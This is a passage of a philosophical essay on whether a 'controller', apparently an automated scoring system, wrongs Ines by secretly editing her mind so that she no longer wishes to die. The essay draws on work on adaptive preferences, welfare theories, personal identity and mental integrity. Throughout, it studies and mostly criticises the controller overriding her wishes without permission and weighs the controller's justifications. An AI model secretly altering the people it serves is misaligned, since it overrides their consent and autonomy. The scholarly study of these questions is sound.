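The argument relies on Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntariness. A choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is objective, so an option that threatens a basic need can be unacceptable whatever the person thinks of it. Someone who hands her wallet to a robber makes a non-voluntary choice in this sense. A person isn't fully responsible for the consequences of non-voluntary choices, and autonomy requires such responsibility. Studies of why people ask to die find that they usually want to avoid pain that nobody can relieve, chronic dependency, or psychological trauma to themselves and their families.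 Colburn judges that many of these alternatives to dying are unacceptable. Most decisions to die are therefore non-voluntary and undermine autonomy instead of expressing it.

One could object that the patient faces an illness rather than a robber, and that an autonomous person has to come to terms with misfortunes nobody caused. The objection has some force, since usually no wrongdoer gains from the patient's choice. But the comparison is still useful. If a woman asks to die because her pain relief is inadequate, her request doesn't excuse the people who should have provided better relief.

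Of the three versions of Ines, the principled one makes the most clearly voluntary decision under this argument. She could easily enjoy another century, so she has an acceptable alternative and declines it. Most real decisions to die are not voluntary in this way. The ill Ines wants to escape suffering, and if it is severe enough, her decision is non-voluntary. The weary Ines is harder to classify because Colburn gives no precise threshold for an acceptable life. She is in no pain and all her needs are met, but a life in which she cares about nothing may still fall below that threshold.

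The edited Ines also passes Olsaretti's test, even if the controller would never let her die. The test concerns why a person acts, and she goes on living because she wants to. It was designed for people whose options someone had restricted, and it doesn't detect a change to the person.

### Who may call a wish distorted

A theory of distorted preferences is dangerous to give to people in power, as disabled people know from experience. In surveys, they rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this so hard to believe that it is called the "disability paradox". One way to resolve it is to say that disabled people have adapted to a bad situation and that their reports are unreliable.

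In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon quotes Elizabeth Barnes's warning that people who misapply the idea of adaptive preferences "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". Someone who already believes that a disabled life must be a tragedy can use the idea to dismiss anyone who disagrees, including the people who know most about it. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that the common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on either autonomy or well-being, don't support such blanket dismissals. Stramondo criticizes bioethicists for making them whether or not they write from a disability perspective.

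The controller could easily make this mistake about Ines. If it assumes that no sane person could want a good life to end, it will regard her wish as a distortion however long and calmly she has held it. An opponent who assumes that four hundred years must be unbearable could dismiss the edited Ines's happiness just as quickly. The remedy is to judge both wishes by the same standards. The principled Ines formed her wish to die over decades, with both life and death apparently open to her, and would keep it if she learned everything about its history. Her wish to live appeared overnight, after someone overrode her. Any standard strict enough to discredit her wish to die would therefore discredit her wish to live even more.

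But we can't take everyone at their word either. Begon points out that oppressed people who had learned not to complain would then have no claim to anything better. Begon's solution is to ask what a preference is supposed to be evidence of. Someone may be a good judge of her own well-being and a poor judge of what justice entitles her to, or the reverse. The weary Ines may be right that nothing in her present life interests her, but wrong to think that nobody owes her any help with it. The edited Ines may be right that she is enjoying herself, but wrong to infer that the controller treated her fairly.

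Begon adds that judging a preference to be adaptive needn't insult the person who has it. Sometimes the preference is a rational response to unjust circumstances, and then the circumstances are at fault. This suggests trying to change the circumstances first.

### An edit or better options

Suppose the woman who thinks she is a burden wants to die because of how others have treated her. The controller can edit her so that she no longer minds depending on her family. Or it can pay for care and make sure her relatives tell her they want her to stay. Either approach might end her wish to die. But after the edit, her relatives would still be exhausted, and the next woman in the village in her situation would also conclude that she is a burden.

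Colburn similarly argues from the paradox that even if most decisions to die undermine autonomy, prohibiting them would undermine it too, because people would then be unable to shape the end of their lives by what they value. Colburn would give people a legal right to a reasonable choice about when and how to die, alongside institutions that ensure, as far as possible, that nobody chooses death merely because everything else is unacceptable. Enoch likewise says that taking away a person's best option without improving the others adds insult to injury.

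Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) builds this priority into its account of autonomy. Autonomy, on this account, places requirements on the options a person has, not on which of them she prefers. Terlazzo offers this as a way to criticise injustice without disrespecting the people it has affected. If we adopted this account, Ines's preference for death could never be the defect, and we would have to look at what else was available to her.

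The controller can reasonably reply that a preference can outlast its causes. A woman who has gone hungry all her life may go on giving her food away after the harvest improves. Better options might come too late to change what she wants, and an edit would work. But others can do a lot before resorting to an edit. They can tell her what they think has happened to her, introduce her to women who eat as much as their husbands do, and give her time. If she learns why she has always put herself last and still wants to, she may have made the preference her own.

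If the objection to her old wish is that other people secretly shaped it, the controller would be replacing it with another wish open to the same objection. A secret edit would leave her no more independent than before by Colburn's test, and an unjust edit would make the new wish no more her own than the old one by Enoch's account.

A direct change to Ines's mind looks much easier to defend if someone else planted her wish to die. Suppose a stranger hypnotised her last week and gave her a wish to die that she had never had before. The controller could undo the hypnosis, and she would surely want it to. But it would be entitled to remove only the stranger's influence. If Ines had already wished to die for decades before she met the stranger, the controller should expect her to still be asking to die after it undid the hypnosis.

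## Whether the person who wished to die is better off

Even if the controller concedes that it wronged Ines and that her wish to live isn't fully her own, it could still point out that she seems to have a good life. A wrong sometimes leaves people better off, as the prank with the bag and the scorpion did. Whether the edit left Ines better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and on whether the person enjoying this life is the one who asked to die.

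### Four theories of welfare

Most discussions of welfare still use the classification from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) proposes another theory, that welfare consists in authentic happiness.

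Hedonism is the easiest theory to apply, because only Ines's experiences matter and the origin of her wish to live doesn't. For a hedonist, the ill Ines is better off if the edit relieves her depression. The weary Ines is better off only if the edit gives her something to enjoy. If the controller merely deletes her wish to die, her days are as flat as before. The principled Ines was already enjoying herself, so a hedonist thinks she was mistaken about her own good when she asked to die. But the edit is only slightly better for her than a refusal, because she gets further centuries of pleasure either way and the edit only spares her the annoyance of being refused.

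Parfit favors a version of hedonism on which one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it, knowing what both are like. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this view, refusing them made his life go better. But if somebody had edited Freud to prefer euphoria, taking the drugs would have been better for him, and the view gives no reason against making such an edit.

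An objective list might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. Parfit's examples of bad things include being manipulated, deceived, or deprived of liberty or dignity. So the edit is bad for Ines on the night it happens, but whatever she learns and makes in the following centuries counts in its favour. Unless manipulation is extremely bad for people, a list theorist will probably conclude that she gained overall. The weary Ines gains much more from mapping underground rivers, which adds to her knowledge, than from carving table legs, as Egan's Peer does.

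On Sumner's theory, a person is well off to the extent that she is happy with her life, as long as her happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. We should normally accept people's accounts of how their lives are going, but we can discount those that rest on ignorance or manipulation. The controller could make the edited Ines fully informed by telling her everything, but her happiness would still not be autonomous, because the controller fixed the standards by which she judges her life.

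Sumner's theory gives a reason to discount Ines's verdict on her own life, but it leaves unclear whose verdict should count instead. The theory also has trouble explaining how things can benefit her after the edit. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone long to own a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. Perhaps the hypnosis did her no good, but once she has the desire, it would be strange to deny that a friend benefits her by giving her the book. Similarly, the edited Ines seems to benefit from a concert she loves, even if she loves concerts only because of the edit.

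### Adding up her desires

The desire theory gives the most varied results for Ines and is the closest to the controller's own scoring. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) defines its simplest form as the view that getting what we want is good in itself for us and not getting it is bad. Most desire theorists give stronger desires more weight. They also need a rule for combining these gains and losses, and *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) distinguishes four candidates.

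Suppose Ines's wish to die has a weight of 50, and the edit replaces it with new desires, such as the passion for rivers, whose satisfaction over the coming centuries comes to 1,000 units. If we leave everything else out, the total depends on whether, under the chosen rule, satisfying a desire adds to her welfare and whether a deleted wish still counts as frustrated.

| Rule | Release | Refusal | Edit |
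|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction adds, and a deleted wish counts as frustrated | 50 | −50 | 1,000 − 50 = 950 |
| Satisfaction adds, and a deleted wish no longer counts | 50 | −50 | 1,000 |
| Satisfaction adds nothing, and a deleted wish counts as frustrated | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Satisfaction adds nothing, and a deleted wish no longer counts | 0 | −50 | 0 |

If satisfying desires adds to welfare, the edit leaves Ines much better off than release would, and her old wish makes almost no difference. If satisfaction adds nothing, the edit can at best leave her as well off as release would, and if the deleted wish still counts, the edit is exactly as bad for her as refusing to release her.

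Desire theorists disagree about whether a desire's weight should depend on how long the person has held it, and Parfit suspects that it should not. If it should, and we give Ines's wish to die a weight of 50 for each of the forty years she has held it, the wish has a total weight of 2,000 and outweighs everything the edit creates.

The figure of 1,000 is also easy to reach for someone who doesn't age. Mild contentment worth 1 unit a year would reach it in a thousand years, and enough such years would outweigh any loss. Parfit compares fifty years of love and great achievement with an indefinitely long life that has a few small pleasures each day and is barely worth living. If we just add up satisfied desires, the second life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit doesn't believe it would be better.

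Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* defends judging a life by the sum of the good in it. A hundred years, each 95% as good as one of Parfit's fifty, seems better than the fifty. Doubling the length again with the same small loss of quality seems better still. After ten doublings the life lasts 51,200 years, each about 60% as good as one of the original fifty, and enough further steps lead to the long drab life. Anyone who prefers the fifty years has to reject one of these steps, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better than it began with.

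Heathwood also notices that if Parfit spent the drab life wishing he had the short one, his constant frustration could outweigh its small pleasures. The principled Ines would be in this position if the controller refused her, because she would live on while still wanting her life to be finished. Editing her removes the wish that would have counted against the controller's plan, so the balance of pleasure and frustration improves even if her days are no richer than before.

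### Whether satisfying a created desire adds anything

Parfit's best-known objection to theories that sum all of a person's desires is a case of addiction. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is unpleasant only if it goes unmet for an hour, the injection feels neither good nor bad, and he will supply the drug for life. You would rather not be addicted and will always mildly regret it. Since the satisfied morning desires easily outweigh that regret, such theories imply that he benefits you by making you an addict.

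Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You have a global preference against being addicted, so the injections do you no good however many you want. He can't ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have, because people in pain would prefer not to have their strong desire for the pain to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that pain isn't bad for them.

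However, appealing to global preferences doesn't show that the edit was bad for Ines. Parfit's addict opposes the addiction both before and after it begins, so the theory can judge the addiction by a preference that stays the same. The principled Ines had a global preference that her life should end, but the controller replaced it with a global preference to live, so the theory has no such constant preference to use in her case.

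Heathwood doubts that the addiction Parfit describes is possible. If you badly want something, know that you are getting it, and still want it while it happens, you would surely feel some pleasure. With that pleasure added, taking the drug is like drinking the morning coffee that a friend introduced you to. If a severe upbringing left someone with a mild objection to such harmless pleasures, it would be best to lose the objection, and next best to enjoy the coffee anyway.

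The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a pill that is closer to what happened to Ines. He imagines being married to Sam, devoted to family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave only desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to satisfy, so the pill would raise his lifetime total of desire satisfaction, and he would have no regret afterwards to offset the gain. John Rawls complained that people who judged their good this way would be "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment for another that promised more satisfaction.

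Arneson points out that if lives built on such different desires can't be compared, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. But most people would be very sad. They might also doubt that the friend's new satisfactions add anything to the friend's welfare, and that doubt leads to a different rule for calculating the sum.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this antifrustrationism. Suppose we paint a tree in Sydney red, then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to see how we have done her a favour. Peter Singer compares such a view to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debt and satisfying it only clears the debt. On this view, Ines's new desires add nothing to how well off she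 is, however many rivers she maps.

Antifrustrationism explains the tree and the addiction well, but it has grim consequences. It implies that a life in which every desire was satisfied would be no better than never having existed, and that a single unsatisfied desire would make it worse. Fehige accepts this. The view also understates how bad death is for people who currently want little from the future. A heartbroken young man might have no plans at all for now, but if he lives, he will have decades of work, friends and children that he can't yet want. Under antifrustrationism, none of this counts as a gain, although that future is an excellent reason to hope he recovers. The view also implies that the weary Ines would lose as little by dying as he would, whether or not she could come to love something again.

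Brian Barry proposed a milder view, that we should favour satisfying the desires people have and be neutral about creating new ones that are satisfied. Granting Ines's wish would then be worth 50 to her again, while the edit would remain at −50 or 0, so granting the wish would be best for her. This view allows that getting what one wants can be good, but it has the same difficulty with the heartbroken young man. It also needs an explanation of why creating a frustrated desire harms someone if creating a satisfied one doesn't help.

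A cleverer compromise makes the answer depend on who is judging. A created desire doesn't count for whoever is deciding whether to create it, but it counts for everybody else. The controller may not include the 1,000 units in its reasons for the edit. A neighbour who learns that the edit is coming and can't prevent it may still benefit Ines by buying her good boots for the caves. This is sensible advice for both. But Ines has no control over the edit either, so she would have to regard it as a benefit while the controller could not. It is odd for facts about her welfare to vary with who is judging, and the compromise works better as a limit on what the controller may cite than as an account of how well she is doing.

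Dale Dorsey, who doubted that adaptation explains what is wrong with adaptive preferences, has a related proposal about reasons. In one of his examples, Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and is about to succeed. She could instead take a pill that makes her want to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks she has reason to promote what she wants independently of the pill, even if the pill would raise her total welfare. A critic can ask why someone who cares about her own good should refuse more of it. If taking the pill seems sad, perhaps that is because it would leave her worse off after all. A desire theorist who keeps the simple sum can still say that Faith has another reason to refuse, such as being true to herself.

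### Whether the old wish still counts

The other choice in the table concerns wishes a person no longer has. Heathwood discusses a puzzle from Richard Brandt in which a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week beforehand his tastes change and he wants easy listening. Brandt concluded that no desire theory could handle such changes. Most hosts would play the easy listening, no matter how long the man had wanted rock and roll. This suggests that a wish stops mattering when a person loses it.

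Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't. The man wanted rock and roll because he expected to enjoy it, so playing it after his tastes have changed doesn't give him what he wanted. But if you meet a stranger with a dangerous illness and hope that they recover, you want them to recover even if you later forget about them.

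The weary Ines probably wants to die only while nothing interests her. If a real interest returned, she would have no reason to regret that her old wish went unfulfilled, so we can leave the deleted wish out when judging whether she is better off. The principled Ines thinks that a completed life should end, and she wants hers to end even if somebody later makes her stop wanting it. Her wish resembles the hope that the stranger recovers, except that it concerns her own life. This difference strengthens the case for counting her wish, because Parfit doubts that the stranger's recovery could make your life go better.

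Parfit also argues that a desire can count after its owner has died. He imagines an exile who tried hard to give his children a good start. Unknown to him, their lives go badly because of his mistakes. Parfit thinks this makes the exile's life worse, and that the same is true if their lives go badly only after he has died, since his death only ensures that he will never know. Someone could extend this argument to the principled Ines, who cared about the shape of her whole life. The edit spoils that shape and ensures that she won't mind.

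The exile's case doesn't automatically extend to Ines, because he never stopped wanting to be a good father, while she has stopped wanting her life to end. If a friend had convinced her that lives can't be complete, we would say that she had taken the wish back, and it would be perverse to keep counting it. But the controller removed the wish without argument, so she never took it back. A desire theorist could reply that the man in Brandt's case didn't reason his way to easy listening either. That is true, but his wish depended on his tastes, and hers didn't. The answer therefore depends on whether the wish was the kind that stops counting once the person no longer has it, rather than on how it disappeared.

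Some desire theories would not count the wish to die at all. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about changes of desire, mentions the view that a person benefits from something only if it happens while the person wants it. The dead want nothing, so on this view nobody could benefit from being dead, and release would score 0. Mark Overvold's version has much the same effect, because it counts only desires for things that can happen while the person exists. Such rules are suspiciously convenient for the controller. They imply that Ines could never benefit from getting her wish, whatever her reasons for it, simply because of when it comes true.

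### Judging from the evening and from the morning

Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* and are glad all evening that you didn't go to a party. Parfit points out that you might have been just as free of regret at the party. If we judged both evenings by the desires you actually have, whichever one you chose would turn out better. He proposes to judge each evening by the desires you would have during it, and to compare the strength of those desires. If you would be only mildly glad at the party but very glad at home, the evening at home is better for you.

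By this method, Ines's strong love of life after the edit counts in favour of the edit, even though she didn't have it the evening before. Heathwood tests the method on a harder case, the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. He also offers a drug that will gradually make you want them and forget your longing for the old ones. You would then get far more of what you wanted than you do now. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he would turn it down and denies that doing so is irrational.

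This may seem evasive, but judging the new life by your present desires has its own problems. You may have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine that you would love, but that doesn't make your usual dull meal better for you. On Heathwood's position, Ines isn't foolish to refuse the edit even if it makes her life better, so the controller can't treat her refusal as a sign that she doesn't understand her own interests.

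Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change people so much that what they come to prefer is then better for them than the alternatives. From the standpoint of the person before the change, however, a different transformation might have been better, one that didn't fit their wants to poor options. Terlazzo holds that both claims are true on most widely defended theories of welfare.

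The edit isn't strictly a case of adaptation, but it is certainly a transformation, and the argument fits it well. The morning after the edit, more life is better for Ines than death, and her friends should help her enjoy it. But the evening before, a different future might have been better for her. The weary Ines could have spent a year with a patient friend looking for something she cared about, and come to love rivers through her own efforts. It would be a mistake to judge whether the edit was good for her beforehand by what is good for her afterwards, even though she is the same woman. The argument helps less with the principled Ines, who wanted no transformation at all.

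*The Desire Machine* describes a machine, built by neurosurgeons, that makes you want everything that actually happens. None of your desires are frustrated, and you sink into lethargy because you never want anything to be different. This is the best possible change if we judge changes in desire by what people want afterwards. But judging by what they wanted before makes nearly every change look like a mistake, including giving up a childhood wish to be an astronaut. Requiring new desires to cohere with old ones doesn't solve the problem, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five.

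The paper's solution is that desires can fit their objects better or worse, as fear fits what is dangerous, and that a satisfied desire adds more to welfare the better it fits. If Ines's love of underground rivers is 90% fitting, its 1,000 units count as 900. If the controller gives her a passion for table legs that is only 4% fitting, its 1,000 units count as 40, which is too little to make up for losing a fully fitting wish of weight 50. This is a plausible way to tell a rich new life from a merely easy one, but it requires desire theorists to accept that wanting something isn't enough to make it good for you. The wish to die needs a weight too, and whoever assigns it has to judge whether a life like hers really can be complete.

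### Who receives the benefit

These sums all depend on the Ines who asked to die being the one who receives the 1,000 units. Williams sets two conditions on any future life I could reasonably hope for. The person who lives it must clearly be me, and the life must be adequately related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all. He applies them to immortality, and fears that a character able to escape boredom might no longer be mine.

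On a bodily account of personal identity, a person survives as long as their living body, including the brain, survives. Williams supports this account with a thought experiment in "The Self and the Future" (1970). Someone tells me that I will be tortured tomorrow, and I am afraid. He adds that I will first lose all my memories, then change in character, and finally acquire false memories of another person's life. I am still afraid. I seem to expect that the pain will be mine whatever happens to my mind beforehand. If that expectation is correct, the pleasures that follow even the most sweeping edit would also be Ines's.

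On psychological accounts, survival depends on memories, intentions, desires and character. Parfit calls two stages of a life strongly connected if there are at least half as many direct connections between them as there are from one day to the next in nearly every actual person. A person survives through overlapping chains of strong connections. An edit that deletes one wish, or adds one passion, leaves nearly all the direct connections in place, so Ines survives it on both kinds of account. But if the controller decides that her wish to die is so bound up with the rest of her that it has to replace her memories, tastes, loyalties and sense of humour overnight as well, the chain breaks. On a psychological account, the woman who wished to die then no longer exists, and the person who wakes up is someone else.

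The controller would then have ended Ines's life while telling everyone that it had saved her. It couldn't claim the 5 points for her survival, and the 1,000 units of satisfaction would belong to the newcomer. The principled Ines would have got something close to what she asked for, though she might still object that she had no chance to say goodbye and that a stranger now has her name, house and friends.

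A careful controller could avoid breaking the chain of psychological connections by changing Ines gradually. In the Brand-New Life, Heathwood stipulates that the drug works gradually so that you survive the change even if a psychological account is true. The controller could likewise replace Ines's character over fifty years, keeping her strongly connected from each day to the next. She would survive on either account, but the person at the end would have as little in common with the original Ines as the overnight stranger did.

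Parfit's own response to cases like this is that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, rather than identity. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), builds a similar idea into an account of people's interests. How strong an interest I have now in a future good depends on how good it is and on how closely my mind is tied to the mind that will enjoy it. We can apply this to the 950 in the table by multiplying the 1,000 in new satisfactions by a figure for closeness, then subtracting the 50 she loses. A narrow edit with a closeness of 0.9 gives 900 − 50 = 850. Replacing her whole character, with a closeness of 0.02, gives 20 − 50 = −30. The edit is in her present interest only if the closeness is above 0.05, the point at which the gain equals the loss.

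The principled Ines might insist that even the narrow edit would destroy her. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he commits himself to the plan in a document that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. Ines could tell a friend the same thing about her view that a complete life should end, and the friend may well owe it to her to honor that request. But the nobleman in middle age still has his memories, his marriage and most of his habits, and it would be an exaggeration to say that he had died. People can decide what they care about most, but they don't die when they lose a value just because they had declared it essential.

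Williams's second condition explains her protest better. The edited Ines may be the same person and still live a life that serves none of the aims she had that evening, because she wanted her life to end and the edit leads her to continue it. The condition is much easier to meet for the ill Ines, who already loves her granddaughter, because a life in which she can feel that love again serves an aim she has now. For the weary Ines, it depends on whether she still hopes to care about something. If she does, a new passion can fulfil that hope. If she doesn't, no future life could meet the condition, even one she would find wonderful.

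That last result looks too strict. It would also mean that recovery isn't good for the heartbroken young man, since he has no aims for the future either. Williams's condition seems right as a test of whether someone now has a reason to look forward to a life, but a life can be good for a person who had no such reason.

### Changes as great in ordinary lives

The controller can point out that ordinary people survive enormous changes and often benefit from them. A child of five who wants to be an astronaut and thinks kissing is disgusting grows up to be a married accountant, with hardly any of the child's desires and few of the memories. Yet nobody thinks that growing up kills the child, or that the adult's pleasures belong to a different person from the child. Gorman reports that critics often accuse Williams of a similar double standard, because he seems to demand more of immortal lives than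 of mortal ones.

Answering that growing up is gradual helps only a little, since the controller can also change desires gradually. A better answer is that most children want to grow up. They try on their parents' shoes, ask what they will be, and look forward to staying up late. They can't foresee what they will care about, but adult life fulfils their aim of growing up, so growing up can meet Williams's second condition even when almost every particular desire changes. The edit fulfilled no such aim for Ines.

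Some adult changes fit this answer less well. Some people who never wanted children have them by accident and come to love them more than anything. Others convert to religions they used to despise. We usually think they are still the same people and that their new lives can go well for them. The controller's reply therefore answers the charge that any large edit ends a person's life, or that she can never benefit from it. It doesn't answer that charge when someone's whole character is replaced overnight, because even a sudden convert keeps old memories, skills and jokes.

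Ines has reason to accept that she would survive the edit. She has probably changed more between the ages of twenty and four hundred than a narrow edit would change her in a night. If changes that large replaced one person with another, the woman who asks to die would be only the latest of several people to have lived in her body, and perhaps a century old. She could hardly call her four hundred years one complete life unless she had survived those changes.

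## Whether changing a mind without permission is wrong in itself

Suppose the edit works as the controller hoped, and Ines is still the same person, her life is better, and she is content. She could still complain that the controller changed her mind without her permission. Some philosophers and lawyers think this would infringe a right to mental integrity, a person's claim not to have their mind altered by others without permission. The right would resemble the familiar right to bodily integrity, which a surgeon infringes by operating on an unwilling patient even if the operation goes well.

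### The housemate with the electrodes

*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas, 2024) starts with a case in which the person seems to benefit. Lucien has been a little gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain. This lifts his mood for a week and, as the housemate knew beforehand, has no other direct effects. Douglas thinks the housemate has wronged Lucien, and most people would probably agree.

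It is harder to say what makes this wrong. The housemate gave Lucien no chance to refuse, but people don't ask permission before complimenting a stranger's clothes either. So Lucien's right to refuse must depend on some deeper right. Douglas tests several candidates for that right by changing the story so that they no longer apply.

| Change to the story | Explanation that no longer works |
|---|---|
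| A tumour causes Lucien's gloom, and he can't influence it | The housemate reduced his control over his mood |
| A barista has been secretly drugging his coffee to make him gloomy | The housemate made his mood less independent of other people |
| The drug makes him gloomy only in wordless dreams that he never remembers | The housemate interfered with his reasoning or self-control |

Even in the dream case, Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien, at least mildly. To test whether this is only a wrong to his body, Douglas imagines a current that alters Lucien's brain just as much but changes nothing he experiences. This would be a lesser wrong, or a different one, so the bodily intrusion can't fully explain the dream case. Douglas concludes that people have a right against interference with their minds.

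The argument depends on intuitions that weaken as the story changes. In the version with forgotten dreams, some people may object to little more than a housemate creeping around the bedroom at night. Douglas also thinks other considerations can outweigh the right, so the controller could accept the whole argument and still say that centuries of good life matter more than a mild wrong.

But what the controller did to Ines may be much more serious than what the housemate did to Lucien. In "Protecting Minds" (2026), a blog post about a new book, Thomas Douglas suggests that an interference may be worse when the mental state it changes is more important. A state can be important because much else in the mind depends on it, or because the person identifies with it, as someone might with their attachment to a friend who died long ago. The principled Ines identifies with her wish to die. The ill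 Ines may not, in which case the edit interferes with something less important to her.

Douglas is unsure whether later effects also count as part of the interference. For example, a secret dose of a mood-lifting drug might eventually give someone a passion for model trains. If such effects count, Ines's new love of underground rivers makes the interference larger, even though it makes her life better.

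### From bodies to minds

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a legal right to mental integrity in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014). Douglas and Forsberg, in "Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity" (2021), quote their complaint that cutting someone's hair can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. Bublitz and Merkel think it is obvious that governments shouldn't use technology to change people's desires and beliefs, even painlessly, and they infer that people must have a right against it.

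Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too quick, because the harm that governments would usually do could justify such a ban on its own. Ines would then have no complaint of her own if the edit did her good, though there might still be reason to forbid controllers in general from making edits. Douglas and Forsberg develop three better arguments for the right but don't claim that any succeeds.

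One argument compares two cases. A barista who thinks a customer looks sad slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee. Another barista thinks a customer looks wheezy and slips in an asthma drug. Both drugs work for a few hours. Giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a different way, although the two drugs intrude on the body to about the same extent.

Another argument is that the usual reasons for protecting bodies also apply to minds. If people own themselves, they presumably own their minds at least as much as their bodies. Some philosophers instead defend a right to bodily integrity because infringing it tends to reduce autonomy, even if not in every case. If the same reasoning supports a right to mental integrity, Ines could appeal to that right even if the edit left her more autonomous.

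The last argument is that technology is making bodily rights less adequate. Magnets held just above the scalp can change how a person feels without physical contact. If a housemate used them at night to dull the pain of someone's sore leg, a law against unwanted touching might not apply.

### Changing the brain or the surroundings

People influence one another's minds all day, mostly without asking, so a right to mental integrity can't rule out every influence. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, discusses Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between direct and indirect influence. Indirect influences, such as arguments, advertisements and changes of scenery, reach the mind through the senses, while direct ones, such as drugs and electric currents, bypass the senses. The usual objection to direct influence is that people have less control over it,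 since they can't question an electric current as they can an argument.

The philosopher Neil Levy proposed a "parity principle", under which altering a person's surroundings is as objectionable as altering their brain to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. According to Ligthart, Levy thinks indirect influences often bypass people's judgement too, and generally cause far more injustice and harm. Bublitz, however, considers influences that bypass a person's control especially troubling. Direct influences can, in general, bypass control even if many advertisements also work without people noticing.

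Levy seems right that how a mind is changed isn't what matters most, since Ines would be no better able to judge a secretly staged reunion than the overnight edit. But this doesn't help the controller, because if the two methods are equally objectionable, we have as much reason to condemn the staging as to excuse the edit.

Levy's principle draws on the idea that the mind extends into the things people think with, such as diaries and phones. Douglas accepts that, if this is true, tearing a page out of someone's diary can infringe their right to mental integrity. Suppose the controller edits Ines and then burns the notebook in which she wrote her reasons for wanting to die. Burning it makes it harder for her to reconsider, even if the notebook was never part of her mind, and that is a reason to object to both the edit and the burning.

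Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), holds instead that the right protects people against some changes made by processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. These include unauthorised brain stimulation, subliminal images, and the "loot boxes" in computer games, which condition players with random rewards. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* similarly defines its right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons. This approach fits the case of the principled Ines well, because she had reasons for her wish and the edit was made without regard to them.

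But harmless influences can also work without reasons. Douglas's example is wearing perfume on a date, which may make the other person feel attracted. Ligthart would exclude trivial influences and points out that people implicitly consent to many others, for instance by going to a crowded pub. Ines, however, didn't consent to the edit by going to bed. Similarly, Douglas says that Lucien's housemate would still wrong him if Lucien knew about the plan and could lock his door but never got around to it.

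### Treating offenders and enhancing people in secret

Douglas, who defends the right, has also argued that it may be permissible to give criminals, without their consent, treatments that alter the brain to make reoffending less likely. *The various faces of vulnerability* cites drugs that reduce sex offenders' libido and a study in which a weak current through the scalp reduced self-reported aggression in a forensic population. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) defends an earlier challenge to the common assumption that offenders must agree to such treatment.

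The argument relies on a comparison with prison. States imprison offenders without their consent, which severely restricts their freedom of movement and association. Many also allow quarantine but forbid compulsory medical treatment, as if bodily integrity were more important than these freedoms. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* doubts that it is obviously more important. If it isn't, a state that may imprison someone for ten years has to explain why it may not give them a drug instead.

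One possible explanation is that the drug is meant to change the offender's mind, whereas prison, which also changes minds and often for the worse, usually does so as a side effect. Ligthart attributes this view to Birks and Buyx, and doubts that the difference matters much in law. Governments must normally show that they infringed a right in pursuit of a legitimate aim, so the infringements they can justify are typically intentional ones. Another objection is that compulsory treatment expresses disrespect. De Marco and Douglas (2021) reply in *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives* that the treatment needn't express the supposed message, the message needn't be disrespectful, or the appeal to disrespect adds nothing, depending on what the message is supposed to be.

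Even if Douglas is right about offenders, the argument doesn't extend to Ines. An offender may have forfeited some protection, as an attacker forfeits the right not to be restrained. People in quarantine needn't have done anything wrong, but they may endanger others. Ines has attacked nobody and endangers nobody. The argument also assumes the state is already entitled to imprison the offender, whereas the controller may not even be entitled to keep Ines alive by refusing her request.

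The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if governments ought to make moral enhancement compulsory, they ought to do it covertly. Moral enhancement here means using biomedical methods to improve people's moral behaviour. Crutchfield treats a compulsory programme as a matter of public health, and argues that a secret one would serve liberty, equality, utility and even autonomy better than an open one. For example, people who didn't know about the programme wouldn't have to be forced to take part.

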